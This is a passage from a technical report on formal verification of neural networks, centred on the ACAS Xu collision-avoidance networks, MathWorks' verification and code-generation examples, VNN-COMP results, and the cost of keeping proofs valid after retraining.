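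The overview says the aim is to verify that the networks correctly reproduce the original lookup tables, but the stability examples prove something weaker. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* divides the range of each of the five inputs into 12 pieces, which gives 12⁵ = 248,832 boxes, and checks whether one network's advisory stays the same throughout each box. The check treats the network's advisory at the centre of the box as correct, so a network that gives the same wrong advisory throughout a box still passes.

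The verifier succeeded on 88,334 boxes, or 35.5% of the operational design domain, and the advisory in all of them was "clear of conflict". The run therefore proved nothing about whether the advice to turn, which prevents collisions, is stable. Smaller boxes would help, but splitting each input into twice as many pieces produces 32 times as many boxes.

The next example, MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh*, divides only the boxes that remain unproved and reports that 99% of the area it examined was stable. This is a much smaller task, because it fixes the distance and both speeds and varies only two angles. The example also found a small patch of strong-right advice surrounded by weak-right and clear-of-conflict advice, where MathWorks suggests further analysis or retraining. Random tests could easily miss such a patch, so the method is useful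 for finding suspicious behaviour even when it does not cover the whole domain.

### From properties to requirements

In MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, the company's own verification function checks the ten properties, which give 186 combinations of network and property. The function handles only robustness, so the example adds layers that turn the other properties into robustness questions. For Property 1, the original score s for clear of conflict must not exceed 1,500. After the change of sign, the added layer produces two outputs:

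0 and 1500 − s

The property holds if the second output is always larger than the first. For other properties, the layers calculate the highest of several scores with max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). These additions are correct and fairly easy to review, but the verifier again analyses a larger network than the one that would run in flight.

The function proved 137 of the 186 combinations, found counterexamples for 47 and ran out of time on two. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47, so the two that the function left unresolved probably hold.

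Three of the counterexamples concern Property 3 and come from the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out in 2017. The MathWorks example follows the competition in including these networks. The failures therefore probably come from a requirement that is too broad, and a manufacturer would have to correct the requirement before using the results.

The sixth example passes a network to α,β-CROWN. It first folds the scaling into the weights, as described above, and exports a new ONNX file. The scaling function subtracts an offset of 7.52 from the scores, but it should apparently add the offset, because the import step has already reversed their signs. The mistake shifts all five scores equally, so it cannot change the advisory. It also does not affect the result for Property 6, the only property MathWorks runs this way, because that property compares scores with one another. In Property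 1, which compares a score with a fixed limit, the same mistake would shift the score by about 15 points out of 1,500.

The results then go into a requirements database. MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* links each of the 186 requirements to a test. No line of code implements a requirement such as Property 3, so the example marks these requirements as implemented on the grounds that the networks are large enough to satisfy them. This fills in the implementation field in the database but does not make the requirements any more traceable for a certification authority.

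The tests check a saved results file rather than running the verifier again. If developers retrained a network and forgot to repeat the verification, the tests could still pass using the old file. Vehicle's hash check guards against this, and MathWorks' customers could add a similar check.

### Simulation and generated code

MathWorks' *Integrate ACAS Xu Neural Networks into Simulink* puts the 45 networks into a model with two moving aircraft. The model converts metric units into the feet and radians that the networks take as input, and a monitor rejects advice when the inputs leave the operational design domain. Because the aircraft fly at constant speeds, the monitor only has to check the distance between them. Engineers can trace a requirement to individual operations in the network and to any code they generate from it.

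For the whole system, the series uses simulation instead of proof. MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI System Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* simulates nine encounters, and the aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart in all of them. If these had been a random sample of real encounters, we could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 28%, at 95% confidence. Given the near collisions that Bak and Tran found, the nine passes are not a good reason to trust the system.

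MathWorks documents code generation separately. Its *How can I generate code from a Deep Learning network with Simulink* explains that engineers must use a block from the company's deep learning library, because the block that runs ONNX files directly works only in simulation. They can then generate C or C++ code for the whole model. According to MathWorks' *Generate Generic C/C++ Code for Deep Learning Networks*, this code calculates with 32-bit numbers and normally stores large sets of weights in separate data files. The weights determine what the network does, so a manufacturer has to control the versions of these files as strictly as the code.

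The code generator can also handle surrounding calculations such as signal processing. MathWorks describes generating code for these and the network in one step, which would remove one opportunity to mismatch units or scaling. Traceability shows which part of the model a line of code came from, but it does not prove that the model and the code give the same result for every input.

The route therefore contains formal proofs about networks, but none of its handovers carries a proof forward:

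| Handover | What passes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| ONNX to MATLAB | The networks, with reversed scores | Sample runs |
| Property to MathWorks' verifier | Input limits and a network with added layers | Review of the added layers |
| MATLAB to α,β-CROWN | A rescaled network in a new file | Agreement on Property 6 |
| Verifier to requirements database | A saved results file | Tests that read the file |
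| MATLAB to Simulink | The networks as blocks | Nine simulated encounters |
| Simulink to C or C++ | The program and its weights | Traceability, and tests that the manufacturer must supply |

### Industrial programmes

Companies have also worked on the chain together in Confiance.ai, a French programme that began in 2021 and involved companies including Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, along with research institutes such as CEA. Its case studies included inspecting welds for Renault and counting gas cylinders for Air Liquide. The programme produced a method for developing trustworthy AI and a collection of supporting tools, but a company still has to connect the tools it chooses.

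CAISAR was one of the tools used in Confiance.ai. Its developers say it was mature enough for industrial use, but the industrial cases are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many properties the tools proved or how much manual work the engineers had to do. CEA-List also names users at the Technical University of Dortmund and the University of Edinburgh, and plans to apply CAISAR to embedded networks in the DeepGreen project.

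The European aviation regulator EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance). Their 2023 report matched formal methods to EASA's objectives for each step of development. The case study was a convolutional network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part, as do the networks Collins contributed to VNN-COMP. The engineers turned knowledge about the part into properties such as monotonicity.

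The study found that formal methods could support several of the objectives, but that large networks and requirements without a precise formula limited their use. The result is encouraging for a network whose inputs have a physical meaning, but it is weaker evidence for camera networks. The case study also concentrated on the trained model rather than the later steps, after which a proof may no longer apply to the product.

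### What each platform covers

This table compares the platforms by activity. A dash means that the activity is not a main part of the platform or worked example. The last column combines the ACAS Xu series with MathWorks' separate tools for code and monitoring:

| Activity | nn-dependability-kit | ALC Toolchain | DNNV | CAISAR | Vehicle | MathWorks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Safety goals | System model | Properties | Properties | Properties in engineering units | Requirements database |
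| Data | Coverage measure | Collection and history | – | Reads datasets | Reads datasets | – |
| Training | – | Yes | – | – | Guided by the property | – |
| Model verification | Yes | Yes | Several verifiers | Several verifiers | Marabou | Own verifier and α,β-CROWN |
| Code | – | Deployment, no proof | – | – | – | C and C++, no proof |
| System argument | Assurance case | Assurance case | – | – | Machine-checked proof | Simulated encounters |
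| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Independent check of network proofs | – | – | – | – | – | – |

MathWorks' *AI Verification Library for Deep Learning Toolbox* describes a monitoring tool that detects unfamiliar inputs and for which engineers can generate code.

No platform fills the last row, even though proof certificates exist. CAISAR comes closest because it can send one property to several verifiers, but these may share code. Together, the platforms cover every other activity, but a manufacturer could not simply combine them, because transferring a result from one platform to the next does not transfer its assumptions.

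### The five features that Cordeiro and colleagues wanted

Cordeiro and colleagues made a different comparison in January 2025. They looked for five features and found no tool or framework with all of them. Vehicle had three, CAISAR had two, and α,β-CROWN had none. The table below lists the tools they credited, including Aster, which like QEBVerif analyses quantised networks, together with later developments:

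| Feature | Credited in January 2025 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications with a precise meaning | Vehicle, CAISAR, CBMC, ESBMC | VNN-LIB 2.0 defines what a query means |
| Help with the embedding gap | Vehicle | *The CAISAR Platform* demonstrates properties in engineering units |
| Help with the implementation gap | CAISAR, Marabou, QEBVerif, Aster, CBMC, ESBMC | CAISAR 4.0 reads quantised networks |
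| Proof certificates | Marabou; general software proofs from CBMC | A common certificate format for verifiers that split on ReLUs |
| Training guided by the specification | Vehicle | No other platform in this comparison has added it |

A tick in their comparison means a tool at least partly addresses a problem. For instance, they credit Marabou with helping with the implementation gap, but also write that verifying an implementation needs a different approach from Marabou's.

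CAISAR now arguably has a third feature, help with the embedding gap. According to its release notes, it already had explicit scaling for ACAS Xu in June 2024, before the comparison appeared, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as such help. CAISAR can include unit conversions in a property. Vehicle can also pass the result to a proof about the whole system, which is closer to what Cordeiro and colleagues wanted. CAISAR still lacks certificates and training guided by the specification, so its later releases do not overturn Cordeiro and colleagues' finding.

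Vehicle and Marabou, the verifier it uses, together have all five features, but they do not form a complete chain. Vehicle does not request a certificate from Marabou, and the final theorem does not reflect any help Marabou provides with the implementation gap. Passing Marabou's certificate to a verified checker, and having Vehicle accept only results that pass, would solve the first problem using existing methods.

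## What keeps the tools apart: retraining, incentives and cost

Existing methods could already close some of the gaps between these platforms, such as the missing certificate between Marabou and Vehicle. Nobody has closed them, so part of the reason is probably not technical. Developers keep changing their networks, which puts the verification evidence out of date, and researchers gain little by connecting other people's software. People in the field also disagree about whether a complete chain would be worth its cost.

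### What retraining invalidates

A proof about a network depends on its weights, so it lapses when they change, even if the new network is better. Other evidence depends on less:

| Evidence | If only the weights change |
|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain | Still valid |
| Data checks | Still valid for the old data; developers must check anything they add |
| Test results and failure-rate bounds | Lapse; developers can repeat the tests if the results did not influence the retraining |
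| Proofs and certificates about the network | Lapse |
| Counterexamples | Lapse as findings, but the inputs make useful tests |
| Limits on rounding error | Lapse |
| Limit on running time | Probably still valid if the code performs the same operations in the same order |
| Proof that any network with the property keeps the system safe | Still valid |
| Monitor that uses a hidden layer | Needs a new threshold |

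For small networks, the proofs are among the quickest items to replace, and redoing them takes far less time than repeating months of failure-free operation. According to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits for all 3,618 instances in VNN-COMP 2026 add up to 147.5 hours, so a tool that used every second would finish in about six days on one rented computer. The ACAS Xu instances would take six hours at most.

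*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) says that developers often cannot validate an updated model from scratch because doing so takes too much computation, takes too long, or requires training data they can no longer access. Missing training data could be a problem for even the smallest network.

### Reusing an earlier proof

Incremental verification is meant to shorten the new proof by using the old one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that records how a verifier split the problem into cases.

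In the earlier proof that y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2.5, the verifier calculated five bounds, but two of them only led to further splits. Suppose retraining changes the weight on the first ReLU's output from 1 to 1.05. IVAN would go straight to the three final cases and need only three calculations, because the new bounds of 2, 2.1 and 2.1 are all below 2.5.

IVAN recalculates every bound for the new network and reuses only the choice of cases from the previous run, so a poor choice wastes time but cannot make the proof invalid. It also drops splits that achieved little in that run and favours ReLUs whose splits worked well.

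If only the last layer changes, the old proof may even show that no new run is necessary. For a property that limits a single output, the result that Ugare and colleagues proved amounts to

size of the weight change ≤ margin of the old proof / largest size of the last hidden layer's values

where "size" means the square root of the sum of squares. In the example, the margin is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and the hidden values have a size of at most 2, so the weights can move by 0.25. The change of 0.05 is well within that limit.

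Ugare and colleagues measured the speed-up on five image networks after different changes:

| Change to the network | Speed compared with starting from scratch |
|---|---|
| Quantisation to 16 bits | 1.87 to 4.43 times |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 1.25 to 2.02 times |
| Random change of 2% to every weight | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| Random change of 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times |
| Random change of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

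IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five networks when the changes were 10%. It did better on ACAS Xu, where it cut the time for the longer proofs after 16-bit quantisation from 305 seconds to 32. The comparison used verification methods from 2021 or earlier on ordinary processors, so the gain over today's best verifiers could be smaller.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines incremental verification as reuse between networks with the same structure and similar weights. Such reuse suits compression and small corrections. If developers retrain from new random weights, each ReLU will probably have a different role, so the cases from the earlier verification will be of little use.

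Other methods reuse results when the query changes but the network does not. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to record combinations of ReLU states that Marabou has shown to be impossible. These combinations remain impossible in any stricter query about the same network. The verifier can therefore reuse them if engineers narrow Property 3 because it was too broad, but it has to start again if they widen it.

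This made the search for the limits of local robustness 1.35 times faster on average, and a spacecraft-docking task 1.92 times faster. The docking figure leaves out 189 of the 680 queries, which could not benefit because Marabou solved them without splitting the inputs.

Reuse has overheads too. One method stores a set of hidden-layer values, called a template, from which the verifier has already proved the property. If the values for a later query fall inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Suppose a network has seven layers, the template comes after the second, and creating and checking templates adds 10% to the normal time. If 60% of queries match, the speed-up is

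1 / (1 + 0.1 − 0.6 × 5/7) ≈ 1.5

If templates match only 10% of the time, the speedup factor is 0.97, which is a slight slowdown. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the match rate varied widely with the network and its training. Their tool predicts whether templates will help and omits them otherwise. On average, it was 1.13 times faster than the earlier template method.

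Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead certify a region of weights before any update. In the worked example, y stays at or below 2.5 whenever both output weights are between 0 and 1.25. If an update raised one of them to 1.4, the method would reduce it to 1.25, and the bound on y would still hold without a new proof. But in their experiments, the guarantee covered only average accuracy on an earlier task and had a small probability of being wrong, so it could not replace a proof that Property 3 holds for every encounter.

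### Records that show whether evidence still applies

Before reusing anything, a manufacturer has to know exactly what the old evidence was about. Keeping the data and training code is not enough to recreate a network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which the same training run on different platforms gave accuracies that differed by 2.9%. The manufacturer therefore has to keep the weights themselves, along with several other records:

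| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the training, validation and test data | Old test data gets into the new training set |
| Hash of the weights and the ONNX file | A proof about the old network passes for one about the new |
| Version of the ONNX operators | Two tools read the same operator differently |
| Property file, VNN-LIB version and scaling | The limits refer to the wrong units |
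| Verifier version, settings and libraries | Nobody can tell which proofs a newly discovered bug affects |
| Number format, compiler options and processor | A rounding limit for one device passes for another's |
| Result file and any certificate | Nobody can check the proof again |

The auto_LiRPA bug described earlier shows why library versions matter. A manufacturer with proofs from α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT would have had to find every network with overlapping average pooling that it had verified with the faulty version.

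Existing practice falls short of this list. Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes leave out the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions. Ladner and colleagues give an exact code version for 12 of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, but the version listed for NeuralSAT is the same as in the 2025 report. Either the team entered unchanged code or nobody updated the record, and an outsider trying to explain NeuralSAT's lower score would need to know which.

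*Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) proposes storing each certificate with its assumptions, the verification procedure and the software it depends on. Developers could then work out which certificates an update affects and repeat the verification only for those. However, this is a design for one system, not a format that other tools share.

### What the competition rewards

None of the 13 tool descriptions in the 2026 report mentions reusing a proof from an earlier version of a network. The competition scores each instance separately, so reuse would earn no points. Certificates, documentation and proofs about compiled code earn none either.

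Developers have a reason to tune their tools to the benchmarks. NNV's team says it adapts its method to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's team says it does no tuning. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and asks people to use the main version unless they are reproducing the competition results. A manufacturer that chose α,β-CROWN for its competition score might therefore run different code from the version that was scored.

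The voting rules also made it less urgent to adopt VNN-LIB 2.0. The benchmarks available only in that version did not get enough votes for the regular track, so a team could ignore the new version without losing points in the main ranking.

The competition has nevertheless done a lot to connect the tools. It requires standard file formats and automatic installation, and in 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform so that anyone can run it on their own server. They plan to switch to VNN-LIB 2.0, which would require the teams to adopt it too. Awarding points for certificates might similarly lead teams to produce them.

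### Licences and maintenance

The seven highest-ranked tools of 2026 all depend on commercial or closed software for at least some tasks, although academics can use PyRAT for free. n2v, in eighth place, is the highest-ranked tool that its developers call fully open source. The summary table in the 2026 report lists no licence for Vibecheck or Bright, although their descriptions mention Gurobi, so readers could miss the dependency.

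A licence fee is probably small compared with the cost of certifying an aircraft. Long-term access is a bigger concern, because a manufacturer may need to run the same version of a verifier years later, after the supplier has stopped supporting it.

University teams also change quickly. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team had six members besides its two leaders. Only one of the six was on the 2026 team, though four others still contributed to the verifier. A tool can disappear from the rankings without being abandoned. Marabou is no longer in them, but Elsaleh and colleagues built on it in 2026. DNNV and ALC Toolchain, by contrast, are dormant.

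It is harder to show that research grants favour new algorithms over maintenance. Kaulen and colleagues thank the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation and DARPA for supporting their research, and CEA-List and MathWorks for paying the competition's computing costs. These acknowledgements identify the funders but not the proposals they turned down. Most accounts of the obstacles also come from people who build the tools, and interviews with engineers who tried a verifier and gave up would be better evidence.

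### Four explanations for the incomplete chain

Cordeiro and colleagues blame languages and interfaces for keeping the tools apart. They argue that researchers have put efficient algorithms first and treated programming-language support as secondary or unimportant. Their ideal is a single language in which developers could build a network, state what it must do and prove that the program does it.

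The best evidence for their view is the mistakes that occur when one tool passes a network to another, such as the bug in CAISAR's conversion to ONNX and the apparent sign error in the MathWorks example. Precise definitions in both tools would make such mistakes easier to catch. But several of the group develop specification languages themselves, and even with a better language, engineers would still lack a formula that defines what counts as a pedestrian.

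Others think scale and missing specifications matter more. In their review, Newcomb and Ochoa name scalability, integration with training and limited real-world validation as persistent gaps. If they are right, joining the tools today would mostly give a certification authority narrow results, such as robustness around single images, that it could do little with.

This explanation is convincing for camera networks but not for ACAS Xu. The best verifiers can prove or disprove the formulas for its properties, but there is still no complete chain from the requirement to the aircraft. The networks Collins Aerospace contributed are similar.

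Manufacturers have reason to wait for settled standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry about the cost of two sets of rules, and a company that builds a toolchain now may find that the final rules require something else. Yet the FAA approved the Collins altitude function without a finished standard, and the drafts do not require formal proofs. Once the standards are published, manufacturers might therefore invest more in data records and testing but little more in verifiers.

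The remaining view is that a safe architecture can make most proofs about the network unnecessary. One such architecture is the safety cage in the ECSS guidelines, which includes a simpler backup controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that certification based only on a pre-deployment snapshot does not suit systems that keep changing. It proposes using monitors to record whether the assumptions behind the evidence still hold, but keeps formal verification as one source of that evidence.

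This kind of architecture works well when the simpler controller is good enough and has time to act. ACAS Xu is a difficult case because its original lookup table may be too large to carry as a backup. An input monitor also would not have prevented the near collisions that Bak and Tran found, because those collisions occurred within the system's normal range. If a function only makes suggestions to a pilot, however, an authority may need only a monitor and good tests.

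Missing specifications seem to be the hardest of these obstacles to remove. Committees can finish standards and programmers can repair interfaces, but nobody has a comparable way to supply specifications for networks that process camera images. For networks with a few physical inputs, interface problems and lack of demand explain more of why the tools remain separate.

### Does AI make the connections cheaper?

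AI has already greatly reduced the work of writing verification software. The clearest example is Vibecheck, which its developers wrote mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The organisers of the 2026 competition recorded no errors for it. An adapter that converts one tool's output into another's input is usually a much smaller program than a verifier, so the work of writing adapters is unlikely to hold up integration for much longer.

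Getting an adapter accepted as part of the evidence is a separate task from writing it. Suppose an AI system writes a converter from ONNX to the format that a code generator needs. Developers can compare the original and converted networks on thousands of inputs in an afternoon, but the certification authority needs a reason to believe that the networks agree on all other inputs too. The manufacturer can provide one by qualifying the converter, checking each converted file independently, or proving the converter correct.

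AI could help most with writing the proof, because a proof assistant can check it without anyone having to trust the AI system that wrote it. But the theorem has to state what both files mean, and ONNX still has no complete definition. An AI system could draft one, but the maintainers of ONNX and of the tools that read it would still have to agree to it. Someone also has to read the theorem and judge whether it states what it should, which the vancomycin theorem did only in part.

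Faster programming could add to the work of approval. When ONNX changes, an AI system may repair an adapter within minutes, but the manufacturer then has to show again that the new version is reliable. Automatic tests and proofs can reduce that work if they run on every version, but the manufacturer and the authority still have to agree on which tests and proofs are enough.
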